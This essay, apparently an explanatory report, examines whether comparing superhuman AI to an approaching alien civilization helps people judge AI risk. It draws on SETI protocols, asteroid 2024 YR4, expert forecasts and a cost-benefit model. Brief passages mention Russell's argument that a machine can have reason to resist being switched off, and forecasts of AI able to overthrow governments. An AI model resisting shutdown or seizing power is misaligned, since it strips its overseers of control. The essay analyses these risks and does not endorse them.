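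Barnett's main charge is that people choose analogies selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming now but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why the animal should not be a golden retriever. He grants that the chimpanzee shows that a system could turn on the people who raised it, but denies that it shows this is likely, since the speaker picked the animal for the impression it makes. Speakers have many comparisons to pick from. *AI is Like…*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the analogies and metaphors in AI policy debates as "a dazzling range".

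Some replies under the essay defended the chimpanzee comparison. One reader pointed out that people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, so the golden retriever is the more selective choice. Barnett answered that training selects for good behavior much as breeding does, while nobody breeds chimpanzees to behave well. Neither could settle which animal was the better comparison without discussing how training works, which tends to support Barnett's view that the argument should rest on the details.

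Other readers objected that he was using analogies too. In his own picture of the future, AIs are "born directly into our society" and people shape them to fill human roles. One critic said that this wording makes readers think of children, which sounds reassuring before anyone has given a reason to be reassured. He replied that he had labeled the passage as a picture, not an argument. Another reader observed that extrapolating from today's language models also assumes that later systems will resemble them.

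In the reply most relevant to the arrival analogy, a reader argued that comparing AI with aliens mainly expresses ignorance. Aliens could be friendly, hostile or indifferent, so the comparison is unlikely to give anyone a detailed and mistaken idea of how AI will behave. The reader thought that comparing future AI with today's language models was riskier, because that comparison seems so natural that people will trust it too much. Barnett was not persuaded, because to him the word "alien" suggests beings who share no history or concepts with people, as well as the Hollywood species bent on extermination.

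They are probably both right, but about different wordings. The version with an email from Sirius conveys that we don't know what the newcomers will be like, while the version with an invasion fleet adds associations from Hollywood films. But even the email version assumes that the newcomers developed without human influence, which is true of aliens and not of AI. A reader who takes the analogy seriously should examine that assumption separately.

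The essay's three uses of analogy also leave out the one that matters most here, which is to draw out a judgment about one case and apply it to another. Thomson invented the violinist for this purpose. The story also puts a picture in the reader's head, but it wasn't meant to explain a new concept, and no one could estimate a frequency from a single imaginary patient. The arrival analogy can work the same way as Thomson's. Barnett's criticism is strong against anyone who treats the aliens as evidence about how AI will behave, but much weaker against the claim that people who do not know what is coming should prepare for it.

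### Whether wording changes opinions

An analogy's soundness doesn't determine whether it persuades people. Researchers have tested several ways of describing AI to the public. None of the experiments below used the alien analogy, but they give some idea of how people might respond to it.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how readers see it. They analyzed answers from 815 Americans, recruited online, who had passed a reading test. Most of them read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Everybody answered questions about AI before and after reading. On 12 of the 13 measures,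 the evidence favored no difference between the two wordings, and on the last it was inconclusive.

A further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, including a passage that compares AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions on AI's effect had shifted than if they had not, and 37 times more likely if confidence in safety testing had shifted than if it had not. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the alien analogy, was inconclusive, perhaps because the group was small. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to a text's content than to its style. If so, calling AI systems "alien beings" may have little effect by itself, and a speaker would do better to explain the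 danger.

Framing can still have some effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, reports an experiment within a nationally representative survey. People who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read about it as "Pandora's box". Pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference on their own, but they changed how the texts affected people.

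*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people, and its result is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to mobilize the public. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Hinton's fleet is plainly about existential risk. Russell's email might do better because it never mentions extinction, but it doesn't mention jobs or children either.

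## Would people prepare for an alien arrival?

Russell, Hawking and Harris cited no evidence for their prediction that people would respond to a message from approaching aliens. Checking it requires looking at cases that only partly resemble an arrival.

### What astronomers have agreed to do

People have already made some plans for contact. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental organization of space specialists, adopted a declaration for scientists working on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Under it, anyone who detected a possible signal would first ask other researchers to confirm it and then announce it openly, and nobody would reply before international consultations. The academy shortened the text in 2010. On June 5, 2026, it announced that it had ratified another version, which covers evidence other than radio signals and pays more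 attention to hoaxes and researchers' safety (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026).

Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) published a late draft of this version in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*. Under the draft, discoverers should have more than one organization check the evidence with different instruments. If the checks confirm it, they should tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, and store the data in at least two places. They should not reply until the United Nations and similar bodies have considered the matter.

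Astronomers could follow these rules for the first few weeks after the email from Sirius, but the draft does not cover the next thirty years. It counts an alien artifact as evidence, excludes unidentified objects in Earth's atmosphere, and makes no provision for visitors on their way. The procedure for consultations about a reply is left to a separate agreement. Nobody could enforce the rules either. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) points out that the 1989 declaration is not binding.

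The planning also involves very few people. The academy's announcement says more than 350 were involved in the update. According to Garrett and colleagues, that is roughly how many people they invited to comment on the August 2025 draft, and 30 filled in the main form. *SETI Post-Detection Futures* (2025) lists work that still needs funding, including research on how societies would react.

Most published work on an actual meeting with aliens seems to be academic argument. *Out There No One Has a Right to Die*, a 2026 ethics paper, calls for rules for first contact with an intelligence equal or superior to ours. It also describes an argument that humans and aliens could never communicate well enough to trust each other, so humanity should be ready to strike first. A first strike would probably fail against a civilization that can cross interstellar space.

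Governments have never received real notice of an alien arrival, so none of this shows that they would ignore it. But they would have to start preparing almost from nothing.

### How people expect to react

Psychologists have mostly studied reactions to much smaller discoveries than an alien arrival. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018) asked roughly 500 Americans recruited online to imagine that scientists had just found microbes beyond Earth. The participants wrote down how they would react, and software counted the emotional words. Positive words made up 5.1% of the text and negative words 1.3%. When the same people described how humanity would react, the figures were 3.8% and 3.0%. People apparently expect others to take the news worse than they would themselves, which may bias predictions of panic.

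A separate group of 256 people read a real New York Times article from 1996 about possible fossil microbes in a meteorite from Mars. They too used far more positive words than negative ones, 4.7% against 0.5%. Another 249 people read about scientists who had created a synthetic cell, and their responses were somewhat less favorable, with 5.1% positive words and 2.0% negative. The difference between the two groups was only marginally significant, so it gives only a little reason to doubt that life from space alarms people more than life that people make.

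Kwon and colleagues report that participants in the first study saw more risk than reward in the discovery, based on two rating questions. This result is hard to interpret because, on the scale they describe, 1 means strong agreement and 7 strong disagreement. The average was 4.0 for concern about risks and 2.5 for excitement about rewards, so on that scale participants were more excited than concerned.

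Kwon and colleagues conclude that people would take such a discovery "rather well", but this is a weak guide to how they would respond to an arrival. Fossil microbes can't act or travel, so people who read about them have nothing to prepare for. The researchers warn that intelligent aliens might provoke very different reactions. They also measured feelings within minutes of people reading or imagining the news, and feelings don't reveal what somebody would do. Someone delighted by a message from aliens might volunteer to help welcome them, while someone terrified might do nothing.

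*From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (2025) describes an older study that came closer to Russell's story. In 2000, Vakoch and Lee asked American and Chinese students about a hypothetical message from an extraterrestrial intelligence. Students could think of the aliens as both benevolent and malevolent. Among the Chinese students the two beliefs were almost uncorrelated, so those who expected kindness were about as likely as other students to expect harm. People who hold both beliefs would not need proof of hostility to see a reason for precautions.

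In a November 2025 YouGov poll, more Americans expected encounters with aliens to be bad for human civilization than good, and many thought aliens would bring new diseases, unintentional harm or hostility. That gives them a motive to prepare, but an opinion poll is a poor way to find out whether they would pay higher taxes for thirty years to do so.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In January 2025 governments received a warning that an asteroid, 2024 YR4, might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. A telescope in Chile had spotted it on December 27, 2024, when it was already moving away from Earth. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modelers, calculated a 1.3% chance that it would come back and hit. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave its likely width as 40 to 90 meters, enough to cause blast damage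 as far as 50 km away. The places at risk lay along a band from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia.

IAWN sent the warning to the UN's space office and to a group of space agencies that plans missions against asteroids. NASA notified other parts of the US government. This was IAWN's first formal notification, according to its *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025). The members had agreed years before to issue a warning for any object more than about 10 meters wide with an impact probability above 1%, so nobody had to argue about whether 1.3% was high enough. At its February meeting, IAWN (2025) planned to notify again if the probability passed 10%, the agreed threshold for planning on the ground.

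After that, people mostly watched the asteroid. The space agencies' planning group, SMPAG, met on January 31 and February 5 and decided it was too early to act or recommend any missions. Astronomers published more than 500 observations from at least 63 observatories and other instruments, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025). Some of the work went on while wildfires destroyed the homes of 150 people who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one of the centers that calculated the odds.

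The probability climbed to 3.1% on February 18. The next day, observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it, and on February 24 IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains why this rise and fall is normal. Each new observation rules out some of the asteroid's possible orbits. As long as some of the remaining orbits hit Earth, they make up a growing share of the total. Once observations rule those out too, the probability collapses. The asteroid still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until February 2026, when observations with the James Webb Space Telescope ruled that out, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

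The episode mildly supports the view that people would respond to a notice from space. Governments received a formal warning within five weeks of the discovery, although the impact had just over a 1% chance of happening. But the asteroid threatened a region, not all of humanity, and nobody built a spacecraft or moved a city. Unlike Russell's imaginary asteroid, this one was not certain to hit, so it made sense to wait a few weeks for observations that would probably show whether it would.

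The planners also knew roughly what they could do if the odds kept rising, and when, whereas nobody could draw up such a timetable for the aliens. In August 2025, when only the Moon was still at risk, the NASA engineer Barbee (2025) and colleagues assessed possible missions. Deflecting the asteroid looked impractical, but a spacecraft could break it up by ramming it, with a launch between April 2030 and April 2032, or with a nuclear explosive launched between late 2029 and late 2031. The best missions to inspect the asteroid first would launch in late 2028, which left about three years to develop them.

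### When people dispute the notice

People have never agreed on the evidence about UFOs. In July, Gallup (2026) found that 37% of Americans thought some UFOs had been alien spacecraft, while 49% thought human activity or natural phenomena could explain all of them. If people reliably prepared for superior visitors, tens of millions of Americans should already be demanding preparations. Yet governments fund little of even the search for alien intelligence, as Wright and colleagues observed in 2022, and private donors fund most of it. Kwon and colleagues write that widespread belief in extraterrestrial life has not caused panic in the United States, Britain or Germany.

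Believers have some reason to stay calm, since the supposed visitors have done no obvious damage and have announced no date. The figure may also include many people who would not bet much on their answer, because telling a pollster that aliens have been here requires no commitment. The poll is a better guide to how the public might receive an official notice. In the same survey, 78% thought the government knew more about UFOs than it was telling. If a president announced that aliens would land in 2060, the half of the public that doesn't attribute UFO reports to aliens might not believe it, and people who suspect the government of hiding the real story might not either.

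The SETI astronomers also worry about this. Michael Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee, said when it announced the new rules that unverified claims could cause confusion or panic in an age of deepfakes. In Russell's analogy the aliens send an email, which would be easy to fake.

### Reagan's alien threat

A real threat from outside might end such quarrels. Ronald Reagan suggested this to the UN General Assembly on September 21, 1987, when he said he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if the world faced an alien threat.

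In the full speech, Reagan used the idea that an alien threat would unite nations more as a way of talking about peace than as a forecast (Reagan Library, 1987). He immediately asked whether an alien force was not "already among us", by which he meant war. This weakens the prediction, because if war already threatened everyone and nations had still not united against it, a universal threat was not enough. Reagan spent much of the same speech attacking the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan and the government of Nicaragua. But he also reported an agreement in principle with the Soviet Union to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, so a shared danger can lead rivals to make a deal without ending their rivalry.

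In a 2020 paper that Wright and colleagues summarize and dispute, Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan argue that contact could make the rivalry worse. They suggest that states would fight to control communication with an alien civilization, because even knowledge that was trivial to the aliens might let one country dominate the rest. A government that believed this, or feared that another government did, would have enough reason to join the fight even if the belief was wrong.

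Wright and colleagues reply that such a monopoly is very unlikely. For one to arise, the signal would have to be rich in information but too faint for all but the largest telescopes, and the science in it would have to be far ahead of ours but simple enough to use quickly. Medieval scholars, for example, could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons. Wright and colleagues also fear that heavy security around telescopes, which Wisian and Traphagan recommend, might provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. They prefer that scientists share their data openly.

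This answer works well for a faint signal from a distant star, but less well for an arrival. Visitors who come in person could explain their science, choose whom to deal with, and land in only one country. Governments would have decades to compete for their favor. Some governments might prefer to deny that anyone was coming, especially if preparing was expensive and the next government would be in office when the ships appeared.

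### What makes people mobilize

The asteroid had nearly everything that makes a threat easy to act on. Three centers calculated similar odds of an impact, and everyone expected more observations to settle whether it would hit. People knew the exact day it might hit, and engineers had ideas about how to destroy it. No country or company had made it or stood to profit from it.

We cannot tell from one case which of these conditions mattered most. UFOs, if they are alien craft, also come from outside, but people disagree about the evidence and have no date or remedy. The lack of preparation for them suggests that an outside enemy is not enough to make people prepare. Reagan's remark is also weak evidence that such an enemy unites people, since he was imagining a case rather than citing a real one.

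Russell's email gives a twenty-year window for the arrival, doesn't state the senders' intentions, and offers no remedy. His story also leaves out the argument over whether the email is genuine. With only an email to go on, people seem more likely to argue for years than to mobilize. The prediction that they would prepare is much more plausible for Hinton's fleet, which observatories in rival countries could all track independently, although people would still not know how to stop it.

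AI meets these conditions less well than the fleet does, because experts dispute both the danger and the date, companies profit from building it, and no one has a proven way to make it safe. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction is at or above the level at which asteroid planners would start preparing on the ground for an impact. But his estimate is admittedly a guess, while theirs would be calculated from measured orbits.

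A speaker therefore cannot safely tell an audience that everyone would prepare for the aliens. The claim that people should prepare still holds, because it does not depend on that prediction. But if humanity would neglect the aliens too, the reason for its neglect of AI would be that people are bad at acting on any distant danger whose evidence they dispute, rather than the peculiar blindness to machines that the joke about the out-of-office reply suggests. A more vivid story would then help less than agreeing in advance on how much evidence would oblige people to act, as the asteroid astronomers did among themselves.

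## Preparing when the date, the odds and the aims are unknown

The email from Sirius gives a range of dates, and its senders ought to know when they will arrive. For superhuman AI, people have only forecasts, and the forecasters disagree by decades and often change their minds.

### Forecasts in place of a message

Russell's aliens were originally due in thirty to fifty years, which was close to expert forecasts for AI at the time. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey whose results first appeared in 2014. The median expert gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by about 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

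Later surveys of AI researchers gave different dates for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median year for an even chance was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in one a year later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. When the surveyors asked about the full automation of jobs, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the dates were much later.

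By November 2026, several well-known forecasts put the date much sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because of AI's success in mathematics. He argues that AI research consists largely of the kind of well-defined problem AI had just learned to solve, because companies care whether a change improves their models and don't need a theory of why it does.

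Two weeks later he brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil saw about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly about whether AI systems that improve AI software could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

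Others doubt that AI is heading towards general superintelligence at all. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to change the nature of the models dramatically.

Harris's figure of 50 years therefore no longer reflects informed opinion. Even Erdil's median is 14 years away, less than half the shortest wait Russell mentioned.

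These forecasts deserve only moderate trust. Nobody has a track record of predicting superhuman AI, because it has never arrived. The record on smaller questions is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters' median predictions of AI's 2025 scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. But the review of forecasting also describes a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% and another quarter at only 30%, and AI solved one the next year.

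Less than a month after the formal warning about asteroid 2024 YR4, new observations had all but ruled out an impact. Years of AI progress have not brought forecasters to a similar agreement. Their disagreement affects how to prepare more than whether to prepare. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a workable plan whichever view is right. Someone who expects superhuman AI in two years would focus on emergency rules and securing existing models, while someone who expects it in 2040 has time to train researchers and build institutions.

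### If the message might be a hoax

The alien story still applies if the message is less reliable. Suppose experts estimate a one in five chance that the email is a hoax. The expected benefit of preparing would fall by a fifth, which would change the decision only if it was already close. Governments would probably spend more on checking the email and favor projects that would be useful even if it were a hoax, such as better telescopes.

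Much the same is true if the odds are reversed and the email is probably a hoax. There is still a 20% chance that the aliens are coming, the same chance Erdil gives to AI surpassing every human expert before 2029. That is well above the 1% chance of impact at which astronomers issue a formal asteroid warning.

A mistaken forecast about AI is also usually less of a false alarm than a hoax email about aliens would be. No aliens come if the email is fake, but if Kokotajlo is wrong about 2029, Erdil's view implies that the same thing will most likely happen a decade or so later. Early work would then still be useful, although some would be out of date because the researchers had guessed wrong about what kind of system was coming. The notice would resemble a hoax only if a forecast like Lambert's were right, and even he expects large changes.

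When people suspect a hoax, they also ask who stands to gain. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Huang has suggested some talk of AI doom is meant to drum up business for the cybersecurity industry. Huang himself sells the chips that AI companies use. A motive is a good reason to check someone's argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### Cowen's radical uncertainty

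Some people accept that AI will transform the world but think uncertainty is a reason not to worry much about catastrophe. *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, by the economist Tyler Cowen (2023), makes the best-known case for this view. Cowen writes that no one at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had any real idea of the changes to come. He thinks people can imperfectly predict the near-term effects of a radical technology, but not the later ones. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely, including the one where AI destroys humanity.

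Cowen also explains why intelligent people might overrate that scenario. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story of destruction is easier to tell. Imagining how a changed society would hold together takes far more thought than imagining an explosion. People who reason about the distant future from scratch will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they continue, without learning anything new.

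He then argues against slowing AI down. He expects the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose instead, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. In his view, people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, so they may as well get its benefits, which might include help with other threats to human survival.

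Cowen rejects halting or slowing AI, but he supports preparing for it through constructive work on alignment, and he has funded some of that work.

### Alexander's starship

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. ("MR" is Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen's essay first appeared.) The fallacy is to infer from "we have no idea what will happen" that things will be fine. To show the mistake, Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. The outcome would be extremely uncertain, and nobody would find that reassuring.

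Alexander had trouble working out the strongest version of Cowen's argument, so he argues against three possible versions. One is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence people should assume that AI won't either. Alexander answers that there is no such record for alien starships or for machines smarter than people, and that anyone can find a reference class to suit their view. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his rough count, a more intelligent human species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, and the earlier one died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Some of his readers call trading such classes back and forth "reference class tennis". Barnett and his critics did the same when they disagreed about chimpanzees and golden retrievers.

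Neither class is a good match. No early human species set out to build its successor, and ordinary inventions don't make plans. But even the comforting class does not imply zero risk. After a hundred safe inventions, Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a 1 in 102 chance, or about 1%, that the next one is unsafe. The record is also less comforting than it looks, because nobody would be here to count an invention that had killed everyone.

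Another version treats extinction as one possibility among many, though the possibilities are neither equally likely nor equally specific. Alexander lists things the starship's crew might want to do, such as study people, convert them to a religion, buy uranium, or settle on Venus. If "the aliens kill all humans" is one of a hundred items on the list, the danger seems to be 1%, and inventing more harmless stories would absurdly lower it to less than 0.5%. Several of the items also leave open what happens to people. Missionaries might kill those who refuse to convert, and a crew that only wanted fuel might be careless about how it got it. The chance of disaster is the sum of the chances of all the ways it could happen, so it can be large even if, as Cowen maintains, each particular story is unlikely.

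The last version is that an unproven danger counts as zero. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence that it didn't. A lack of evidence is informative when we know something about similar cases. If no one has shown that a drug cures cancer, it probably doesn't, because most drugs don't. There are no similar cases for starships.

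Alexander shows convincingly that uncertainty alone cannot make a danger small, but he does not answer Cowen's claim that stasis is no longer an option. The starship analogy could not help him answer it, because preparing for a starship means giving up only what is spent on the preparations, while halting AI also means giving up whatever good it would have done. Cowen could therefore agree that ignoring the starship would be foolish and still oppose a halt to AI.

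### Why ignorance does not mean 50% either

Alexander ends by proposing that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives another number should have a specific argument for it.

This rule has the fault he found in counting scenarios. Suppose people know nothing about the visitors and ask whether they will kill everyone. There are two answers, so the chance is 50%. If people instead ask whether the visitors will kill everyone, rule over them, ignore them or help them, there are four answers and the chance is 25%, though people know no more than before. The four outcomes can't each be 50% likely, because only one can happen and the total would be 200%. Philosophers call dividing probability equally among the possibilities the principle of indifference, and they have long known that the result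 depends on how the possibilities are divided.

The rule is harmless for nonsense words like "greeblic", since nobody has a second way to divide up the possibilities. It fails for aliens and AI, where the possibilities can be divided in many ways and none is neutral. Alexander doesn't rely on the rule in practice. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and says he reached that figure by thinking about the question at length, so it is a judgment about AI that doesn't depend on the starship analogy.

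Complete ignorance therefore supports neither "almost certainly fine" nor "even odds". Cowen would put the burden of proof on those who are worried. In *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an EconTalk podcast interview, he argued that they need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. But the evidence a government needs depends on the policy, and funding a laboratory requires much less than closing an industry.

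### Huang, Hinton and the bus

Huang and Hinton's dispute in 2026 was also about how much weight to give an uncertain estimate. In September the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe. Huang said it was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. He also called such predictions "hurtful" because they might scare young people away from college. Scribner describes the estimate as the chance of societal collapse, while Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

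Hinton had already conceded much of this in August, when he told CNN that estimates like his were a "wild guess" because there was not enough evidence to calculate a precise probability. In October, he answered Huang with the comparison to a bus that has a 10% chance of crashing and added that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

Other researchers' guesses are not far from Hinton's. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because some of the answers were very high. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says that three of the four versions of the question produced a median of about 5%, and the other produced 10%.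 Estimates also depend on who is asked. People who chose to attend the event in the 2026 paper's title, a talk on the subject at Harvard, gave an average of 50.5% beforehand.

Huang is right that nobody has calculated the risk, since even a thousand guesses don't amount to a calculation. But that doesn't mean people should act as if the risk were zero, and Huang doesn't fully do so himself. Constantin reports that he said in the same interview that AI labs that lack control over their systems should not release them.

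The bus analogy makes a 10% risk feel as large as it is, but it also makes refusing look harmless, because someone who turns down a bus can take the next one. A patient with a fatal illness may sensibly accept an operation that kills one patient in ten, and most people would board the bus if it were the only way out of a flooding town. Cowen thinks that people are in something like the flooding town. The analogy is also an argument for not boarding, which in the AI case means not building. Hinton could use the same bus to argue for preparing, by asking whether anyone has checked the brakes, and he and Huang would disagree less about that.

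### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows when the size of the number matters. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if people do nothing more, *r* the share of that risk that preparation would remove, *L* the loss in a disaster, and *c* the cost of preparing. Preparation is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that a disaster would cost 100 years of world output, and that preparing would cost 0.02 years of it, which is about a week's worth, or more than $2 trillion. If preparing removed 10% of the risk, it would pay for itself as long as *p* was above 0.02 ÷ (0.10 × 100), which is 0.2%. If it removed only 0.1% of the risk, *p* would have to be above 20%.

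The table adds a more drastic measure, such as a long pause in AI development, on the assumption that the lost benefits equal a full year of world output. All these inputs are illustrative.

| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | Break-even *p* at a cost of 0.02 years | Break-even *p* at a cost of 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 20% | Never worthwhile |

In the top row, the cheaper program is worth its cost at Hinton's 10 to 20%, at the researchers' median of 5%, and even at the 1% that Laplace's rule gives for an ordinary invention, so the argument between Huang and Hinton hardly affects it. The number matters much more for the pause, which would be justified at Hinton's range but not at the researchers' median.

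Someone who considers extinction far worse than a century of lost output can use a larger *L*, and every break-even figure falls in proportion. But with a large enough *L*, almost any precaution seems worthwhile against almost any imaginable danger, including many that nobody should spend money on.

The alien story helps people judge only some of these quantities. It makes vivid how much they could lose and persuades them to take seriously the danger from a more capable stranger with unknown aims. But it gives them no reason to think that preparing would work. Against visitors a million years ahead, all of humanity's efforts might remove a thousandth of the risk or less. At a thousandth, even the cheaper program would need a 20% chance of disaster just to break even. People who feel sure that they should prepare for the aliens therefore either assume that preparing would do some good or feel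 that a civilization should not wait passively, whatever the odds.

For AI, *r* has to come from what is known about AI. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling AI that far exceeds human ability. Those odds are alarming, but *r* can still be useful. If extra research raised an approach's chance of success from 30% to 31%, the chance of failure would fall from 70% to 69%, which removes about 1.4% of the risk. The relevant figure is the effect of the next piece of work, which is probably largest while few people are working on the problem.

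### When preparing backfires

Preparation can also make things worse. Humanity might build weapons that alarm peaceful visitors, or one country might seek a private deal with them and so start a war with its neighbors. With AI, Cowen worries that if America waits, the world will get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement to prevent this. Safety research can also backfire if it makes models reliable enough to sell and the revenue funds stronger ones.

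The calculation can allow for a program that might increase the risk. Suppose that a program has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of increasing it by a tenth. On average it removes 2% of the risk, so the break-even *p* for the cheaper program rises from 0.2% to 1%. If the chances are equal, *r* is zero, and even a high *p* can't justify the program, because it raises the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. Anyone who proposes a pause by one country, for example, has to show that its rivals would not take the lead.

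### When waiting is better

It can be worth waiting for better information, as the space agencies did with 2024 YR4. Suppose people will learn in a year whether the danger is real. Until then, *p* is equally likely to be 40% or zero, an average of 20%. Suppose also that a year's delay makes preparation a tenth less effective.

If *r* is 10%, starting the cheaper program now has an expected gain, after costs, of 1.98 years of output. Waiting, and starting only if the danger turns out to be real, has an expected gain of 1.79. Starting now is better because waiting can save at most the program's small cost, while the delay loses a tenth of a large benefit. For the pause, waiting is better, with an expected gain of 1.3 years of output compared with 1 for pausing now, because it gives an even chance of avoiding a large and useless expense. Pausing now becomes the better choice if a year's delay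 would remove more than a quarter of the pause's effect.

So a person can consistently want research to start now but a pause to come later. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Kokotajlo, who expects AI companies to automate their own research by about 2027, thinks people will probably lose control unless the companies slow down substantially. If he is right about the date, delaying a pause by a year could eliminate nearly all of its effect. Many researchers no longer seem to want to wait. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

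Waiting for more information also helps only if the information comes. A telescope might reveal a distant ship's speed but not its crew's plans, whereas people can learn something about future AI from weaker systems. Some of the best information comes from preparing, because people have to build the telescope before they can observe the ship.

A middle course is to prepare to act without yet acting. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask it to slow anything down yet. Developing such tools would require giving up far less than a pause would, and would make a later pause more likely to work, particularly if the tools let rival countries check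 on one another.

### What a stranger's aims might be

The largest unknown, so far folded into *p*, is what the aliens want. People could try to infer this from the message. Conquerors would benefit from surprise, so the message itself is slight evidence that the aliens are not coming to conquer. But a civilization certain of winning would not need surprise. A promise of friendship would add very little evidence, since aliens who wanted people to stay unprepared would promise the same.

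The journey is better evidence of the visitors' aims, because travel between stars must take enormous effort and those who make the trip presumably want something. Even if most civilizations were content to stay at home and harm nobody, those civilizations would not be the ones to visit us. The visitors would therefore be less likely to leave everything as they found it, though they need not be hostile.

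A more hopeful argument is that a civilization must outgrow violence to survive long enough to cross interstellar space, since it might otherwise destroy itself with its own weapons. But peace among its own members does not require kindness to outsiders. A peaceful town will still drain a marsh to build houses, whatever lives there. Great intelligence does not guarantee kindness either, if Bostrom is right that it can be combined with almost any goal. Hawking took human history as a warning about alien contact, but that history is the record of a single species, and mostly of how its members treated one another.

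It is easier to guess what the visitors would need than what they would ultimately want. Almost any large project takes energy and materials, and goes better if nobody interferes. Russell similarly argues that a machine can have a reason to resist being switched off, whatever its goal is. The danger therefore depends less on whether the visitors hate people than on whether their project requires something people need. Alexander's settlers care nothing about Earth, but they would do it no harm because they thrive at 800 degrees Fahrenheit and want Venus. Equally indifferent settlers who preferred a cooler planet could wipe out humanity.

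Since the visitors' aims are unknown, the best preparations are those that would help whatever the aims are. Weapons would help only against visitors who were both hostile and beatable, and might provoke the rest. Finding out what the visitors want would help in every case, as would agreeing beforehand on who may negotiate with them and what nobody may give away.

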